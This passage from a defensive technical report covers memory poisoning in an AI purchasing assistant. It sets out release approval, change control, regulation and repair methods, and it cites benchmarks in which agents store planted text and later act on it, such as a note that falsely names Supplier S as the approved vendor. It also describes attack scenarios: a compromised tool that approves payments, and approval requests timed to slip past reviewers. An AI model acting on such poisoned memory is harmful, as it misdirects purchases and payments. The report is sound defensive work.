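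| Exposure review | Reviewers read all 214 chunks that at least 1% of expected queries retrieve |
| Poisoning tests | No harmful action in 300 independent scenarios; the attacker had 500 practice attempts |
| Ordinary tasks | 188 of 200 completed with the defences, 191 without |
| Write rules | Version 14: only the purchasing department sets preferences, outside content counts as untrusted, and payments go only to accounts on the approved list |
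| Expiry | Untrusted notes after 14 days, exceptions after 30 days, the whole approval after 90 days |
| Approvers | Tomas Reyes, head of purchasing, for the instructions; Ingrid Solberg, finance director, for the remaining risk |

Provenance coverage is easy to inflate. A source field that contains only "agent summary" should count as missing because it doesn't show whose text went into the summary.

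The record should also include an estimate of how large the memory will be when the approval expires. Suppose the assistant proposes 200 notes a day, the gate holds 20, and the purchasing department rejects all 20. If four-fifths of the other 180 are untrusted and expire after 14 days, the memory will hold about 2,000 untrusted notes at a time. The remaining 36 a day don't expire, so they add 3,240 notes over 90 days. By then the memory would have more than 8,200 notes, of which the company vetted 3,000 before release. The finance director is therefore approving the write rules as much as the snapshot, and should ask whether the tests included a memory of about that size.

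The assistant must not be able to edit its own release record. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and the company can apply the same restriction to that record and its hashes.

Software can fill in some of the fields. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool that supports snapshots and rollback and labels each entry by type of source. The tool's benchmark has 40 hand-picked attack texts, so even with a perfect score it could still miss about 7% of similar attacks.

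After release, the company also has to connect the record to individual actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this "decision–action lineage". It is an auditable chain from the source data through retrieval, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. For the chair order, the retrieval log would need the release number beside each note and chunk so an investigator could see which approval covered each one.

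RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* describes disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once it is no longer needed. Purging limits what an old entry can do, but it destroys evidence of when the entry arrived. The company could instead encrypt old snapshots, give the key only to investigators, and set a fixed date for deletion. The assistant then couldn't retrieve anything from the snapshots, but the company could still compare them.

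### Changes that need fresh approval

ASD's ACSC gives a hypothetical example that closely resembles the purchasing assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

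The company should therefore decide before release which changes end the approval. New tools and permissions belong on the list, along with these changes to the memory, the index and the models:

| Change | What it invalidates | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New source | The list of people who can write to the index, and the exposure ranking, because new chunks displace old ones | Source approval, scans of the new chunks, and the exposure ranking for their topics |
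| New write route | The claim that the tests covered every route | The inventory, and the gate and multi-session tests for that route |
| New embedding model | Every similarity score | The exposure ranking, hub scans, replays and multi-session tests |
| New language model | The results on what the assistant stores and acts on | The gate tests, replays and multi-session tests |
| Merge of memories between agents | The limits on who could write to each memory, and the checks for conflicting notes | Source approval, the conflict checks and all the tests |

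A new embedding model can change how often a poisoned chunk is retrieved, even though the documents stay the same. A chunk that used to appear for one query in a thousand might now appear for one in ten, and a company that compared only text hashes would miss the change.

Developers can also add a write route without noticing. AWS warns against validating only input from the public interface while skipping tool outputs, messages between agents and memory consolidation. By that standard, a nightly job that merges duplicate notes is a new write route and needs approval.

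Merging two approved memories creates a new one that hasn't been approved. If the invoicing agent has 2,000 notes and the purchasing assistant has 3,000, the merge creates six million pairs that the assistant could not have retrieved together before. A fragment in one memory may complete a fragment in the other. Even genuine notes can become wrong after a merge. For example, "Pay on the day the invoice arrives" may suit one department's invoices but not a disputed order.

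Small routine updates can add up to a large change. If a random 1% of the chunks change every week, about 41% of the index will have changed at least once after a year. The record should set a limit on cumulative change. With a limit of 10%, the company would need to approve a new snapshot in the eleventh week.

### Approving every change, a sample or the riskiest

Suppose 500 chunks and notes change in an ordinary week, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. The company could read all of them or a random 10%. Or it could sort them by risk, read all 60 items in the high-risk class and sample 5% of the rest. The high-risk class includes new instructions, payment details, text from new authors and any entry that has become one of the most retrieved.

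| Method | Items read | Time per week | Chance that a reviewer reads a given poisoned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 500 | 16.7 hours | 100% |
| Random sample | 50 | 1.7 hours | 10% |
| By risk class | 82 | 2.7 hours | 100% in the high-risk class, 5% elsewhere |

Sorting by risk takes an hour longer than the random sample, but it covers every change in the class where poison could do the most harm. Its weakness is that an attacker will try to write something that gets sorted into the low-risk class, as the note about Supplier S would be if the assistant phrased it as the result of a past comparison.

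The 5% sample measures how often this happens. After 14 weeks, reviewers would have read 308 of 6,160 low-risk changes. If none of them belonged in the high-risk class, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the low-risk changes were misclassified. That could still be about 60 changes, so the sample can't rule out a single attack.

Approving every change makes sense for instruction files, which are short, change rarely and often load in every session. It can also make sense for a whole agent when it is first deployed. ASD's ACSC recommends phased deployment, in which an organisation expands an agent's access and autonomy step by step. The company could launch the assistant without payment tools, review every change for a month, and use the results to decide which kinds of change belong in the high-risk class.

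### When approval becomes a formality

A sceptic could object that these procedures produce signatures without much scrutiny. The finance director would be signing for text that nobody has read, because reading all 38,791 chunks at two minutes each would take about 1,300 hours, or 32 weeks of full-time work.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes several ways approval can fail under this kind of load. An attacker can time a dangerous request for a busy period, when reviewers approve requests without inspecting them. If unanswered requests go through automatically after two hours, an attacker can submit one late on Friday and have it approved before anyone returns on Monday. A short description can also mislead the approver, for example if "Update customer record" refers to a direct change to a live database. These are threat scenarios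 rather than measurements, but all three could affect the purchasing department's queue of held notes.

The objection is correct about reading every entry, but reviewers can concentrate on the chunks that are retrieved most often. The 214 most exposed chunks make up less than 0.6% of the index, and reading them takes about seven hours. Each one appears for at least 1% of expected queries, and every query returns five chunks, so together they account for at least 214/500, or about 43%, of the chunks the assistant retrieves from the index.

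For the other chunks, the approver relies on the source. The finance director accepts that a supplier is allowed to describe its own products in its catalogue, that a named employee is responsible for the file, and that nothing in it can authorise a payment, but doesn't vouch for every sentence.

This still leaves about 38,200 chunks that no human has read. The record should state that number so that the finance director can decide whether the limits on the assistant's actions are strong enough to make up for the missing review.

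The company can also use the log to check whether reviewers are reading the chunks they clear. A reviewer who cleared 371 flagged chunks in 40 minutes spent between six and seven seconds on each, on average. A more direct check is to add 20 harmless decoys to the review queue. A reviewer who misses eight of them would probably miss real poison too. An approval request that nobody answers should count as refused.

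### What outside guidance recommends

Most of the outside documents on memory poisoning are advice. OWASP (2025) covers Memory and Context Poisoning as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the entry's nine guidelines and checks them against a health-data assistant he built. They include scanning every memory write before storing it, allowing only authenticated and curated sources, recording where memory entries came from, keeping snapshots for rollback, and requiring human review for high-risk actions. They also include expiring unverified memory and preventing an agent's own output from automatically returning to trusted memory.

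Most of these guidelines correspond to a line in the release record, but a team can appear to follow one and miss its purpose. Under the entry's guidelines, an agent needs two factors before it uses high-impact memory, such as a provenance score and a tag showing that a person has verified it. Velida's sample code, which he has not put into use, accepts a message if its trust score is at least 0.7 and either a person has verified it or it is less than 24 hours old. New messages start with a score of 1.0 by default, so a message that an attacker has just planted could pass both conditions without anyone checking it. The security reviewer should check what evidence supports each factor, as well as whether there are two.

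A team can use MITRE's ATLAS catalogue to look for attacks missing from its tests. ASD's ACSC recommends both ATLAS and OWASP's material for threat modelling.

NSA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026) followed the next day. Although government agencies wrote it, the guidance is only advisory. It recommends mechanisms for returning an agent to known-good behaviour, a trusted registry of outside components, and agents that take the trust level of their data sources into account. It also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the company could use the purchasing assistant to recommend chairs but would struggle to justify a version that pays suppliers.

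NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary too. Nguyen and colleagues say that the framework and NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning cover AI systems broadly. They wrote their paper in response to a NIST request for information, so NIST was still gathering evidence on the subject.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, which the Article describes as manipulation of the training data set.

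A memory store is not a training data set in the usual sense, so the wording on data poisoning may not apply to it, but the general duty of resilience looks broad enough to cover a poisoned memory. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. An agent that saves its own mistakes as notes raises a similar problem, though it is unclear whether saving notes counts as learning under the Act.

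According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed the dates for these high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Buying office supplies isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the purchasing assistant. It would apply to an agent that ranked job applicants. A company can also make advice binding on itself, for example by promising a customer in a contract to follow OWASP's guidelines. The release record should list such promises separately from advice, because the finance director can accept a departure from advice but can't waive a legal duty or a customer's rights.

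### Memory threats in sixteen frameworks

Following a well-known security framework would not be enough to cover memory poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories that include memory poisoning. They report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. They also list dormant poison in shared vector databases among the attacks for which the frameworks offer few established countermeasures.

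Non-determinism and data leakage were more neglected than memory. They had the lowest average scores, 1.231 and 1.340, on a three-point scale where the researchers expected an average of at least 2. Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when given the same input again.

OWASP's agentic security project had the best overall coverage, 65.3%, and led in the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office led in development and operation. The 65.3% is hard to reconcile with the statement that no framework covers most of any category. The scores may run from 1 to 3, with the percentage calculated as the average score divided by three. An average of 1.96, just below the expected minimum, would then give 65.3%, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

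The comparison has other weaknesses. A generative model drafted the first list of about 1,700 threats, one certified specialist did the initial review, and part of the survey was unfinished when the paper appeared. The researchers also left out threats they considered already documented for single AI models, so the scores may be of little use for judging poison in one agent's private memory. The purchasing team can use OWASP's list to look for gaps in its design, but the team still needs its own inventory of write routes.

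## Tracing and removing poisoned entries

If the purchasing assistant acts on a poisoned note after release, the company has to find out which entry caused the action, when it arrived and what the assistant has since derived from it. The company can do this reliably only if the assistant has recorded what it retrieved and where its notes came from, so before release the team has to prepare for removing poisoned entries.

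Recording sources matters because the model writes much of the memory itself. In one test run in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), the model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes deletion as a cascade through logs, summaries, embeddings, shared memories and stored skills. A system that summarises without recording its sources loses the links needed for this cascade.

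The team should also practise deleting a note. Munirathinam (2026) points out in *memorywire* that the memory framework Cognee doesn't reveal its records' internal identifiers when it stores them, so outside software can't delete an individual record.

The repair has seven steps:

1. Stop all writes to memory.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Find the responsible entry by counterfactual replay.
4. Follow its descendants, the entries that the system derived from it, through summaries and shared memories.
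5. Remove these entries or restore a clean state.
6. Test the assistant again.
7. Review the actions it has already taken.

### Stopping writes and preserving evidence

The team makes the memory read-only and pauses the jobs that merge and expire notes. A merge could copy the poison into another summary, and expiry could delete the note the team is looking for. The team then saves a snapshot of the memory and its logs, and investigates using a copy.

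Telling an agent that it made a mistake does not repair its memory. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a "relapse" test, in which a user explicitly corrects the agent but the malicious memory stays in storage. The attack succeeds if the agent later retrieves that memory and returns to the attacker's choice of tool.

### Finding the responsible entry

When someone reports a bad recommendation, the team can check the retrieval log for the notes and chunks the assistant used. If the log is missing, the team can rerun the search, but only on a memory snapshot from around the date of the recommendation, because the results depend on what was in memory then. After a drift alarm, the team starts with sessions that show the changed behaviour.

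Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine counterfactual replay with a search for memories that contradict their neighbours. For each harmful event, they remove one retrieved memory $m$, repeat the retrieval and let the agent answer again. The memory's influence is

$$I(m) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-m}),$$

where $q$ is the request, $y$ the original output and $y_{-m}$ the output without the memory. The harm score $h$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. If removing the note about Supplier S changes the recommendation, the note scores 1.

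A language model then compares similar memories and gives each one an anomaly score based on how strongly it contradicts the others. The final ranking weights influence at 0.6 and the anomaly score at 0.4. The researchers analyse all the harmful events before deleting the top-ranked memories, so that an early deletion can't distort later results.

In tests against the MINJA attack, the deletions reduced attack success on a question-answering task from 50–70% to 0–10%, depending on the model. On a shopping task, they reduced it from 80–83% to zero. Deleting the same number of memories at random helped little or not at all.

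The method failed when poison made up about a quarter of the memory. At 25%, the question-answering attack still succeeded 40–70% of the time after the deletions, and at 24%, the shopping attack succeeded 80–87% of the time. When several poisoned notes can each cause the harm alone, each one's influence score falls to zero. The notes also support each other, which makes them look less anomalous. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier state of the memory when it is this heavily poisoned.

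The results below that limit may also be optimistic, because they use the weight that worked best on the same question-answering task, and that weight may not suit another agent. With GPT-4o on that task, attack success after the deletions was zero with a weight of 0.6, but 34% with 0.4 and 29% with 0.8. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a separate benchmark, a method adapted from MemAudit removed only 31% of the faulty memories, even with some access to the answer key. That benchmark also covers outdated memories and memories about the wrong user, which MemAudit wasn't designed to find.

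Deleting a poisoned entry can work well once the team has identified it. In *MemPoison*, deleting known poison from the store and repeating the retrieval made more than 90% of the poisoned responses clean.

### Following the entry's descendants

Deleting a note doesn't change a summary that already contains the note's claim. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a repair that uses a record of each summary's sources. The repair retires every summary that drew on the deleted note, then rebuilds each one from any sources that remain.

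Ordinary memory software doesn't reliably withdraw the items affected when a source becomes invalid, for instance because someone deleted or corrected it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six memory systems and found that they left 69.8–94.3% of affected items in use. MemoRepair withdraws all of these items before repairing any. It then rebuilds what it can from valid sources, and returns an item to use only if the new version passes a check and any rebuilt items it depends on have passed too.

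This reduced the share left in use to zero, but that result follows from the design and assumes complete provenance. Much of the derived memory was lost. After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Attempting every possible repair on the second benchmark restored only 5.5%.

If the provenance is incomplete, the team can search for entries with a similar meaning, but it must decide how similar a match has to be. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to delete their location. A strict search finds "I live in Paris" but may miss a message about running beside the Seine. A looser search finds both, but in the purchasing assistant's memory it would also return many genuine notes about Supplier S.

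Claims spread over several entries are especially hard to remove. In *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark for deleting private facts, facts that followed from a chain of relations were the most recoverable after cleanup in 12 of 16 configurations. Poison could survive in the same way. If the team deletes the note that the company prefers Supplier S, the assistant can still infer the preference from two remaining notes, one recording that Supplier S belongs to the Halden group and the other that the company buys from Halden first.

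The search also has to cover memories that other agents share with the assistant. If the invoicing agent copied the note, its copy could return to the purchasing assistant after the repair.

### Deleting, restoring or rebuilding

Wang and colleagues compared several repair methods on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Every method started with the faulty memories already identified. Their own method traces what depended on those memories, keeps any results with independent support, and reruns the steps that affect the answer. The third column counts only cases that the method had initially repaired.

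| Method | Correct answer after repair | Failed again when rerun | Genuine memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every retrieved memory | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

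The paper emphasises the 85.3%, but a company also needs repairs to last. Multiplying the share repaired by the share that stayed repaired gives about 63% for selective reruns, 68% for the language model's plan and 78% for rerunning nearly everything. A company that rarely repairs its memory can easily afford 24 model calls per case.

These tests provide little evidence about how well the method removes descendants, because 141 of the 143 derived memories it checked had independent support. The support check also accepts an entry if one unaffected source supports any part of it, so a summary containing a genuine delivery address and a false preference could remain unchanged. The purchasing team should rebuild such a summary.

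Restoring a snapshot works without full provenance, but only if the snapshot predates the poison and the agent can't alter it. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026), backups outside the agent's control reversed every corruption tested, but how to choose a trustworthy backup date remained unsolved.

### A note written on day 10 and detected on day 46

Suppose the company takes a snapshot of the assistant's memory every night. The write gate admits 36 permanent notes a day and 144 untrusted ones that expire after 14 days.

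On day 10, an employee pastes in a supplier's claim that Supplier S is the approved vendor for office furniture. The gate misclassifies the claim as a fact from the employee and stores it permanently. On day 20, a merge job condenses the note and eleven genuine ones into a summary and keeps the originals. By the time someone detects the problem on the evening of day 46, the assistant has also saved six records of orders based on the false claim.

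| Choice | What the company loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the note | One false note | The summary and six order records |
| Delete the note and its descendants, and rebuild the summary | Any useful details in the six order records | Copies that the provenance records missed |
| Restore day 45 | The 180 notes from day 46 | The note, the summary and most or all of the order records |
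| Restore day 15 | About 1,100 permanent and 2,000 untrusted notes | The original note |
| Restore day 9 | About 1,300 permanent and 2,000 untrusted notes | Any earlier poison |
| Rebuild from the release snapshot and approved sources | All notes since release that nobody can confirm | Poison in the release snapshot or an approved source |

If the team has good provenance records, it should delete the note and all entries derived from it. If the merge had deleted the eleven genuine notes, the team could recover them from the day 19 snapshot and rebuild the summary.

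If the records are incomplete, restoring the day 9 snapshot is safer. An employee can then review the permanent notes written since that day before the assistant uses them again. At 30 seconds per note, this takes about 11 hours. The snapshot also contains about 1,300 untrusted notes that have since expired, so the team has to apply the expiry rule again. It should also check for other outdated entries, such as a delivery address that an employee corrected on day 30.

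Rebuilding takes the longest, but it makes sense if the team can't tell when the poisoning began. The assistant has stored 1,656 permanent notes since release, and checking each one against its source would take about 55 hours at two minutes per note.

### Asking the agent to clean its own memory

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier approach, asking the assistant to find and remove the poison itself, in 310 cases from programming and science, daily life and office work.

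Each case begins with a clean memory. While working on a task, the agent encounters the attacker's text in a message, a file, outside content or an installed tool. The researchers check whether the text's meaning has entered memory, then make two copies of the poisoned memory.

With one copy, the agent receives a new task that contains no attack. The attack succeeds if the agent recalls the poison, acts on it and causes the intended harm, which must appear in an external record such as a mailbox. With the other copy, the agent receives a request to check its memory against the authoritative files and to correct or delete only what is unsafe. The request doesn't identify the poisoned entry.

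The benchmark reports four rates:

- **Poisoning** is the share of all cases in which the malicious content persists in memory.
- **Exploitation** is the share of poisoned cases in which the later task causes the harm.
- **End-to-end attack success** is the share of all cases that pass both stages.
- **Selective repair** is the share of poisoned cases in which the agent removes or neutralises the poison and preserves every genuine memory it was supposed to keep.

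The researchers tested all 24 combinations of two agent systems, four memory mechanisms and three models. The table shows results averaged over the three models. "Native" means the agent's built-in memory files, and Mem0-Graph adds links between memories that mention the same people or things.

| Memory | Agent system | Poisoning | Exploitation | End to end | Selective repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
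| Native | OpenClaw | 83% | 63% | 52% | 68% |
| Native | HERMES | 78% | 67% | 53% | 45% |
| Mem0 | OpenClaw | 77% | 57% | 44% | 62% |
| Mem0 | HERMES | 93% | 62% | 57% | 51% |
| Mem0-Graph | OpenClaw | 75% | 57% | 43% | 60% |
| Mem0-Graph | HERMES | 94% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| A-MEM | OpenClaw | 86% | 58% | 50% | 90% |
| A-MEM | HERMES | 89% | 54% | 48% | 31% |
| All combinations | | 84.2% | 59.6% | 50.3% | 56.1% |

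The highest and lowest repair rates for poisoned cases both came from A-MEM, with 93.3% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and 21.2% on HERMES with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A team therefore can't choose a memory mechanism by its repair rate in another agent. Repair rates also varied by model, averaging 66% for GPT-5.5, 61% for MiniMax-M3 and 41% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But MiniMax-M3 had the lowest end-to-end attack rate, 40%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

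Agents removed the poison in 86.3% of poisoned cases but preserved all the required genuine memories in only 62.5%. A company that checked only whether the poison was gone would therefore overestimate how well the repair had worked. Losing even one required memory counts as a failure, so the 62.5% figure doesn't measure how many memories the agents lost.

The researchers ran each case once per combination, and the language model that judged most results agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. The benchmark also examines only the entries the memory software exposes, so it could miss a hidden copy. *Forget the Lineage* found that one version of Mem0 writes the text of deleted memories into a history table.

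These results show that self-cleaning is unreliable, but they don't establish that the poison itself interferes with the cleanup, because the benchmark doesn't compare the agent with an unaffected one. Interference is plausible, since an agent that accepts a false note as company policy may use it to decide which other notes are wrong. Recognising a risk also doesn't reliably prevent attacks. In tests by Bai and colleagues, GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet more than half of the attacks succeeded.

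The purchasing team can instead have a separate model, with no access to the assistant's tools, propose which notes to delete. The purchasing department then approves the list, and ordinary software deletes the notes.

### Retesting and reviewing past actions

Before allowing writes again, the team has to close the route through which the poisoned entry got in. In the invented case, this means correcting the gate so it no longer treats pasted supplier text as an employee's own statement. Otherwise the same claim could be stored again the next day.

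The team then reruns the harmful tasks in new sessions, along with ordinary tasks that depend on genuine notes. It should also inspect the remaining entries. Lin and colleagues warn that a lower chance of retrieving a memory is weak evidence that the system has forgotten it, because the remaining entries may still reveal its content. The team can give a model all the remaining notes about Supplier S and ask whether they imply that the company prefers that supplier.

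After repairing the memory, the company still has to deal with any orders and payments that the poisoned note influenced. It can use the retrieval log to find the sessions that used the note or its descendants. If these were 2% of the 7,200 sessions from day 11 to day 46, the company has 144 sessions to review. It can replay them without the poisoned entries, starting with those that led to an order, to see which recommendations change. An employee then has to decide whether to cancel each affected order, return the goods or warn the colleague who relied on the advice.
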